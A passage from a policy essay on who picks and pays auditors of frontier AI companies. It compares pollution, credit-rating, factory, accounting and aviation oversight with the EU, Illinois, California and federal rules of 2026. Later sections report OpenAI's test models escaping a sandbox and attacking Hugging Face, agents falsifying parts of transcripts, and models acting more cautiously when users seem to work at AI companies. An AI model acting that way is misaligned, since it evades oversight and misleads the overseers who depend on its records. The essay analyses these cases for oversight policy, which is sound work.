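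After the crisis, S&P and Moody's paid large settlements to the US government over their mortgage ratings, and promised again that business concerns wouldn't influence their judgement. Congress passed a major financial reform in 2010, but it did little to change who pays for ratings, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Herpfer and Maturana find no sign that the agencies became less protective of paying clients in the loan market, where the pattern stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016. This finding weakens the theory that concern for its reputation keeps an overseer strict, since the agencies' reputations were badly damaged in 2008.

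The banks that made these loans seem to have understood the problem, because they charged more interest when the agency had a stronger reason to avoid a downgrade. Investors who later bought the loans seem to have been less aware of it. Similarly, people who know the terms of an AI evaluation contract might be able to discount a favourable report, while most readers can't.

Charging investors for ratings wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because an investor who already owns a bond also wants it rated well. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned toward their investor clients' positions. This bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably more likely to notice it.

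### Factory inspectors

Global brands pay auditors to check whether the factories that supply them use child labour, block fire exits or underpay their workers. These audits sometimes fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified the working conditions at a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large auditing company did all the audits and found an average of 6.5 violations. The researchers compared audits of the same factory with one another, so lasting differences between factories couldn't explain the results.

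| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| An auditor had inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The most highly trained auditor had taken one more course | 0.14 more per audit |
| The auditors had worked longer at the auditing company | More, but with diminishing gains |
| The team was all women, compared with all men | About 6% more |
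| The team was mixed, compared with all men | 7% more |
| An auditor had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| The visit was unannounced | No clear difference |

Unlike the Gujarat study, this one had no backchecks, so it can't show which reports were accurate. A returning auditor might overlook problems out of friendship, or might know the factory well enough to ignore trivial ones. The auditing company assigned staff mainly by language and availability. This wasn't random, but it makes the comparisons fairer than if factories had chosen their own auditors.

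The 8% difference and the 80% fall in Gujarat aren't directly comparable, because the first counts all violations and the second counts only false reports of compliance. The suppliers also had less control than the Gujarat plants. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid usually couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. This suggests that choosing the inspector may matter more than paying, but neither study tests the two separately.

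The results on training and experience are a reason not to attribute everything to money. Short and colleagues also interviewed managers at several auditing companies, and few worried about sending the same auditors back to the same factory. Some pointed out that this made the audit quicker and therefore cheaper.

### Company accounts after Enron

Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen risked losing both sources of income if it upset Enron's managers.

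Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Listed companies still pay their auditors under the act, but much else changed:

- Hiring: a committee of independent directors appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. Managers no longer do this.
- Other services: the auditor can't also keep the client's books, design its financial computer systems or run its internal audit, among other things. It can still give tax advice if the committee agrees.
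- Rotation: the partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it have to leave the account after five years, though the firm can stay.
- Job moves: a firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the past year.
- Inspection: a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. Levies, mostly on listed companies, pay for it.

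The strongest evidence that any of this worked comes from inspections. Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect auditors on their territory, even when those auditors had clients listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

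DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that they tended to be worse auditors. Their former clients were more likely to get a warning from the next auditor that they might go out of business. Inspection may therefore improve audits partly by driving out firms that don't expect to pass.

The evidence on the other changes is thinner. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied partner rotation in China and found that auditors demanded more corrections in the outgoing partner's last year and the new partner's first. Rotation may work partly because a partner who knows that a colleague will soon take over the files has a reason to fix any problems in them. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found no consistent link between some of the services that the act banned and later corrections to companies' accounts, so the ban may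 have mattered less than the scandal suggested.

The effect of letting directors hire the auditor is hard to measure because all listed companies had to adopt the rule at about the same time. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed 30 auditors, who said that audit committees had become much more active and powerful. But in a number of cases, managers still seemed to drive the decision to hire or dismiss the auditor. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could have the same problem if it had the formal right to choose an evaluator but relied on managers to recommend one.

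According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress left this requirement out of the act.

The auditors also needed oversight. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired staff from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG's staff went back over those files before the inspectors arrived. The Gujarat auditors knew only that one in five of their readings would be backchecked, whereas KPMG knew which audits the board had chosen. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

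### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Freedman and Hadfield used Boeing as an example of a company that can't decide alone whether its planes are safe, but Boeing's own employees make many of the official safety findings.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new plane, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts on its behalf. At Boeing, the FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported to the FAA. From 2009, Boeing appointed and managed them. There were about 1,500, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

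The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included the safety assessment of a new flight control system called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

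In its 2020 investigation, a House of Representatives committee described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

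In 2016, during certification, Boeing also made MCAS more powerful and let it operate at lower speeds. FAA staff who were deciding how much training pilots needed didn't know about the change, so even an honest reviewer with the old description would have reached the wrong conclusion.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020. Boeing still employs the representatives, but the FAA now has to approve each new one and assign its own staff to advise them. Representatives can talk to the FAA directly, and supervisors who interfere with their work face fines. For critical new features, the agency has to check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the decision.

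An expert panel required by the law found in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities to retaliate against representatives, but that the company could still do so through their pay and furlough ranking. So few new aircraft designs go through certification that nobody can yet say whether the law has made approvals stricter.

The FAA has since begun sharing a narrower task with Boeing, issuing the final certificate for each finished plane. The FAA had taken this task away from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, the two began doing it in alternate weeks. This would make it easy to see if Boeing's representatives found far fewer faults than FAA inspectors did.

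### Which results carry over to AI?

Pollution auditors, rating agencies and factory inspectors report differently when the terms of their work change, and AI evaluators probably do too. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI. Many of the auditors in Gujarat seem to have skipped the measurements altogether, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do anything like this. METR called some of Anthropic's evidence inadequate while Anthropic could still veto the review.

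Backchecks are harder to copy because AI evaluation has few settled standards. In Gujarat, both inspectors measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method, and a legal limit told them what counted as too much. Suppose an AI evaluator reports that a model completed 10 out of 100 hacking tasks, and a backcheck with similar tasks finds 16 out of 100. The standard error, a measure of how large a gap chance tends to produce, is:

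√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 100) ≈ 0.047

The gap of 0.06 is only about 1.3 times the standard error, so it could easily be luck. With 1,000 independent tasks each, the standard error would fall to 0.015. The same gap would then be four times the standard error, which would be very hard to dismiss as luck.

Even then, the first evaluator might have been honest. The second team might be better at getting the model to perform, just as better-trained factory auditors report more violations. A backcheck of an AI evaluation would therefore need to repeat the evaluator's own tests with the same tools, to check whether it reported them truthfully, and run new tests, to check whether it missed something.

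AI evaluations can be easier to recheck than factory inspections. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so a backcheck ten days later never measures quite the same thing. An AI company can save the exact version of a model that the evaluator tested, along with the transcripts, and let someone else rerun the tests months later. This works only if the company keeps everything and the second team gets the same access as the first.

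Saved versions don't help readers who want to know about the model in use today. If a company changes a model a few weeks after an evaluation, even an honest report can be out of date, much as some FAA staff were working from an old description of MCAS. The aviation case suggests that a company should have to tell the reviewer about later changes that could affect the conclusion, and that the reviewer should be able to reopen the evaluation. An annual audit could check whether the company reports such changes.

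Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable inspectors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. OpenAI's November pilots involved four organisations with quite different skills. If a lottery assigned an interpretability company to investigate security permissions, the inspection would be independent but not very useful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn about the client, which would suit embedded assessments. For now, it may be easier to randomly assign the backcheck than the main evaluation, because repeating a known test takes less specialised knowledge.

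Training more evaluators might not help much unless someone other than the AI companies chooses among them. With more evaluators to choose from, a company could more easily find a lenient one. Research that Herpfer and Maturana cite found that the quality of S&P's and Moody's ratings of company bonds fell when a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor.

Rotation is also harder in AI because there are so few people to choose from. The factory audit research is a reason to use new auditors, but also experienced and well-trained ones, and in AI the experienced people have often worked with the same companies before. An evaluator could at least change who leads each assessment and let the new leader read the old files. In partner rotation, this kind of review by a successor seemed to make outgoing auditors more careful.

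The protections for Boeing's representatives would fit AI company employees who help outside assessors fairly well, because both work for the company and know facts that the overseer needs. A right to talk to the overseer directly and penalties for managers who interfere don't depend on settled standards or a large supply of auditors. But aviation's experience suggests that these protections aren't enough if the same managers still set the employee's pay.

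The accounting oversight board may be easier to copy than it seems, even though its inspectors check work against detailed auditing standards that AI evaluation mostly lacks. An inspector of AI evaluators could check whether an evaluator ran the tests it described, kept the results that looked bad and told readers what it couldn't examine, all without knowing how safe the model is. Similar checks would have caught any auditor in Gujarat who reported a reading without taking one.

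## How far does the law take these choices away from AI companies?

No law in force in December 2026 stops frontier AI companies from choosing their own auditors, the way Gujarat's pollution regulator stopped factories from choosing theirs. Europe asks AI companies to use outside evaluators or explain why they haven't, and Illinois will require the largest ones to hire auditors from 2028. California is building a register of auditors but doesn't yet require frontier developers to hire one. Governments can also investigate a company without its consent, and several began to do so in the second half of 2026.

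### A scheme for auditing the whole company

In January 2026, before most of these laws existed, Brundage and colleagues set out how audits of frontier developers could work. Auditors would examine a company's models and systems, computing hardware and decision-making. Covering all of these is meant to avoid abstraction errors, such as judging a company by its well-guarded public model when an internal one has far broader permissions. A company can also change a system's risks without changing the model, for example by adding a tool or loosening a filter. Each finding would therefore come with conditions and lapse when they no longer held.

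The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and limited internal information about it | The auditor relies heavily on the company's statements |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Deeper access to key systems, samples of training logs, decision records and staff interviews | The company could probably still deceive the auditor on purpose |
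| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any area of concern | Deliberate deception is harder, but the auditor can't rule it out |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Very little, if the methods work |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI would be an AAL-1 audit if judged only by its length.

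The levels would make vague launch announcements more informative. A company that now says independent experts tested its model would instead have to say it had an AAL-1 audit, and an informed reader would know that the auditor had taken a lot on trust. A casual reader might still think that an audit at any level means a pass.

Companies could still pick and pay their auditors under this scheme, but with less freedom. Auditors would disclose financial ties, work on standard terms that make it harder to shop around for a lenient one, and wait before moving to or from a job at a company. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US accounting oversight board, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say on the nonprofit's standards. Several of the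 authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which might do such audits, so they have an interest in creating demand for them, although the nonprofit they propose would also police their employers.

AEF-1, the evaluation standard that Transluce plans to use at OpenAI, covers the conditions of a single evaluation rather than the safety of a whole company. Like the assurance levels, it binds a company only if the company agrees to it or a law adopts it.

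### Europe asks for an evaluator or an explanation

*AI Audits*, a 2025 memo on European and US rules, explains that the EU's AI Act does not itself require outside audits of general-purpose models. The closest thing to a requirement is in the voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all signed by September 2025. Signing gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, but it isn't conclusive proof.

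The code asks a company to include in its report on each model any results from independent evaluators and outside security reviewers, or to explain why there are none. It excuses a company from outside evaluation if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

A company could abuse the second excuse fairly easily, because evaluators are scarce and the company judges who is qualified. The code is still stricter than OpenAI's promise to use third parties "when available and feasible". The code suggests searching for evaluators through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and anyone can see whether a company made one.

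The company picks and normally pays the evaluator. It must take a bad result into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but a bad result doesn't automatically stop a launch. The European Commission can step in if it thinks the company has broken the Act.

### How California and New York lost their audits

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report certain incidents and protect whistleblowers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). An earlier version also required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act similarly lost an annual audit requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the Californian bill to tech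 industry lobbying.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, lists three more Californian bills from 2025 that included independent audits only in earlier versions, two of them about chatbots and one about AI in health care. By July 2026 the state had enacted no audit requirement for AI. The committee found a possible explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, who called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and wanted professional standards, certification and penalties for bad auditors in place before anyone had to hire an auditor.

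The business groups had a point, since a mandatory audit by an unqualified firm could do more harm than no audit. But few people will train as auditors while nobody has to hire them. A law can address this by requiring audits from a date several years away, as the deleted Californian clause did.

Supporters of SB 53 describe its approach as "trust but verify". According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the means to check. That seems to overstate the state's ability to check, because Singer and colleagues also say that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. Without these improvements, the state has to rely mostly on companies' own documents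 to check them.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois followed California and New York in 2026 with a law based on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it kept the audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers of the largest models and requires those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

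The law takes away the company's power to decide whether an audit happens, and limits its control over the auditor's access. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has to publish. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking, but it can't use secrecy as a reason to withhold them.

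The company still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The company and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company can hire a different auditor next year if it dislikes this year's report. The Act doesn't require the company to rotate auditors, and it doesn't require auditors to have a licence or to wait before taking a job at the company. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for AI.

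Illinois already requires companies to share its costs of administering the Act, so it has a way to collect money from the whole industry. Gujarat paid auditors from a common pool in its experiment, and Illinois could do the same with this money, but legislators used it only for the regulator.

The company also keeps much of its control over scope. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework that the company wrote. The law lists ten subjects for the framework, among them outside testing and the risks of internal use, but leaves most of the substance to the company. This kind of audit could therefore encourage companies to promise less. If a company promises that outside experts will test every major model before staff can use it, and then skips one test, the auditor should report a violation. A company that promises only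 that it "may" consult outside experts, as OpenAI does in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, can consult none and still pass.

Nobody outside the company is guaranteed the full report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company may cut trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what it cut and why. Regulators who ask for the report also get a redacted version. An earlier Illinois bill, described in *AI Audits*, would have given the attorney general the unredacted text. That would have been better, because a regulator who sees only what the company left in can't tell whether the cuts were justified.

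After a bad audit, the auditor recommends improvements, and the attorney general can sue over the underlying violation. A court can fine the company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for OpenAI or Anthropic it is trivial. The Act gives the state no power to block the model. Publicity and lawsuits may matter more to a company than the fine. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court, and suggests that they review "the role of legal privilege in audit processes". If companies respond by sending more of their safety discussions through lawyers, auditors may have trouble seeing those discussions.

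### Registers, licences and assigned evaluators

California returned to auditing in September 2026 by regulating the auditors instead of the companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that set up a framework for verification organisations and a state registry, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says that AB 1405 bars anyone from offering or carrying out an AI audit without registering, and that SB 813 sets up working groups to develop standards. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* reports that the registry should be fully operating by January 2029.

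A register could eventually solve a problem that Illinois leaves open, because an auditor that the state can strike off has more to fear than losing a client. But a register doesn't give companies a reason to hire a strict auditor, and they can pick the most lenient one registered.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. A 2026 law directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

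A federal discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 goes further than any of these state laws. CAISI would license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and discipline auditors who broke them. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. The auditor would have to send its results to CAISI, which could refer a case to the attorney general. Companies would still choose their auditor from the licensed firms, but a lenient auditor would be reporting to the body that controls its licence.

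Anthropic published its own proposal that month, which the California committee also describes. Developers would have to engage at least one independent evaluator with access to unredacted risk reports and the most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review, which could criticise the company's conduct but not reveal confidential details. Anthropic also wants the government to explore licences and to provide public or pooled funding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic is asking for a stricter rule than the one it is now subject to, though a rule that also binds its competitors would put it at less of a disadvantage than binding itself alone.

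On December 7, 2026, a California legislator introduced a bill that would take the choice of evaluator away from the company. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes it as requiring "state-assigned embedded evaluators" at developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about one.

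The table compares the rules and proposals that provide for outside audits or evaluations.

| Rule or proposal | Who picks the auditor or evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the full findings | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Company | Normally the company | The company, which puts the results in its report for regulators | The company must weigh it; the Commission can act if the company broke the law |
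| Illinois | Company | Company | Company; regulators and the public get a redacted report | Recommendations, and possibly a fine for the violation |
| California's 2026 laws | Company, from a register | Company | Depends on the law that requires the audit | Depends on the law that requires the audit |
| Federal draft | Company, from licensed firms | Presumably the company | CAISI receives the results | Possible referral to the attorney general |
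| Anthropic's proposal | Company | Company, public money or a pooled fund | The evaluator, who publishes a review without confidential details | Publicity; Amodei also wants a power to block release |
| Assure Act | State | The announcement leaves this open | The announcement leaves this open | The state could issue orders after a serious incident |

The table leaves out SB 53 and the RAISE Act because neither requires an audit. Only the Assure Act, which is still a bill, would let someone other than the company pick the evaluator.

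### Investigations that need no invitation

Public authorities have some power to examine a company that hasn't invited them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

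The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests from which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but is less convincing for one that ends with a break-in at another company. It also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though OpenAI could reply that it never meant the test to leave its own machines.

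An exemption for work on models before release might not cover the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It described only the second as unreleased, so GPT-5.6 Sol may already have been on the market. But if the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the Commission's new powers will be weakest in the months before release, when an internal model may be most dangerous.

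CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state called the attack on Hugging Face a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

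These cases can cover OpenAI's own conduct, which the company kept out of METR's investigation. An investigator with a subpoena can ask who knew about the agents' activity in June and what they did about it. The company can contest the demand, but it can't limit the questions to 18 days in the summer or end the relationship.

So far the public has seen only demands for documents, a complaint in court and a reported plan to investigate, but the cases are just weeks or months old. They also have limits that more time won't remove. The FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, which is better suited to a false promise to customers than to a dangerous internal experiment that no customer knew about. A lawsuit over an attack can't begin until the attack has happened. And much of what these authorities know came from the companies, which could decide next time that disclosure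 isn't worth the trouble.

### What companies have to report

A legal duty to report incidents takes away a company's choice about whether to report them, if the law defines an incident broadly enough. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". Illinois will allow 72 hours, or 24 if somebody faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Assure Act would cut these periods to 24 hours and one hour, respectively.

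The definition has mattered more than the deadline. The Illinois law, whose definitions closely track California's, covers four kinds of incident:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.
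- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

Nobody has reported injuries or a billion dollars of damage from the attack on Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could plausibly apply. KQED concluded that California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, partly because it happened during a safety test. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record in some transcripts. A lawyer could argue that this was deception outside a test meant to elicit it. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold. A law about catastrophic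 AI risk should make clear whether it covers an attack by about 700 agents on another company.

Reporting deadlines also depend on what the company notices. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the break-in that Hugging Face announced on July 16. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report, and might never have to.

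Even when a company reports an incident promptly, the report goes to the government and not the public. Illinois exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law, and the state agency will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in January 2029. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack because the victim and then OpenAI chose to disclose it. Secrecy may make companies more open with regulators, but customers and other possible victims also have an interest in knowing about incidents.

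Illinois will also require large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The requirement covers even models that are never released, but the company itself assesses the risk and writes the summary.

### What employees may say, and to whom

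An employee may know about a problem that the company hasn't recognised or doesn't want to report. California and Illinois both give such employees limited protection. In Illinois, a developer may not punish staff for disclosing a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but this covers only staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

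The protection covers disclosures to the state, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues who can deal with the problem, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. An engineer who tells METR that the monitors were off for ten days would have less protection than one who tells the attorney general. If the Illinois rules had applied to Korbak, they probably wouldn't have settled whether OpenAI could dismiss a contact for the way he spoke to METR. Legislators could fix this by also protecting disclosures to the auditor that the Act requires.

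Large developers in Illinois will also need an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This would have helped OpenAI's board learn about staff concerns. But the law doesn't guarantee that reports reach Kolter and Christiano, the two most independent members of the committee that can stop a release, because they sit only on the nonprofit's board.

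In California, an employee who successfully sues over a violation can recover attorney's fees, according to a summary by the California Legislature. This helps because few people can afford a long case against a company with billions of dollars. But recovering fees doesn't restore an employee's career in an industry with only a handful of employers.

### Objections and replies

Critics of mandatory audits doubt that enough people can do them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports his view that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Few organisations could meet his standard today. Brundage and colleagues would let several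 specialist groups work together under a lead auditor, which is more realistic than waiting for a firm that can do everything. California's ban on unregistered auditors could make the shortage worse at first if registration is slow or costly.

The annual audit in the Illinois law is unlikely to delay new models, because it isn't tied to a launch and the company can release a model while the audit is under way. For the same reason, an audit can come too late to affect a release. The Assure Act would require assessments before release and before internal use, which could catch more problems but would probably cause more delay. The length of the delay would depend on whether an evaluator already works inside the company and knows its systems.

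Companies reasonably fear leaks, and the Illinois legislators addressed that fear. The Act lets companies restrict copying and note-taking, and it exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom of information requests. With those protections, it is hard to see why regulators shouldn't receive the full report.

Box-ticking is a more serious worry. An auditor can confirm that a company has a policy, a responsible executive and a record of the required meetings without learning whether its models are safe. The Illinois law requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which should discourage the most superficial audits, but it can't make up for tests that don't work. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Transluce found that models behave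 differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to give more cautious answers to users who seem to work for AI companies. The effects were small on average, but an auditor working from a company's offices might see slightly more cautious answers than the public does.

This is a reason to check facts that don't depend on a model's behaviour, such as whether monitors were running, although an audit limited to those facts would cover less than its supporters hope.

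Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, calls placing auditors alongside a company's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". State assignment under the Assure Act would remove the company's power to choose a sympathetic evaluator, but the evaluator could still become friends with the staff. The state would also have to rotate evaluators before they became too comfortable, and short postings would give them less time to learn how the company works.

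The regulator could be captured as well. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member standards commission with two seats for businesses that develop or use AI. The advocacy group Encode asked for the legislature to appoint some members so that no single branch of government had too much influence. Experts also move between government and AI companies. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. None of this suggests they did anything wrong, and the state needs people with that knowledge, but a small group of experts will write the rules, enforce them and work for the companies that have to follow them.

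Having several regulators provides some protection, because a company that wins over one state still has to deal with other states, the FTC and the European Commission. Companies complain that they have to prepare the same evidence several times. The memo *AI Audits* argues that a company could use one set of documents to satisfy the European code and the audit bills that Illinois and Michigan were considering in 2025. The Illinois law also lets developers comply by following a federal rule if that rule includes equivalent reporting and audits. A single national system would be cheaper, but anyone who wanted to weaken it would need to persuade only one regulator.
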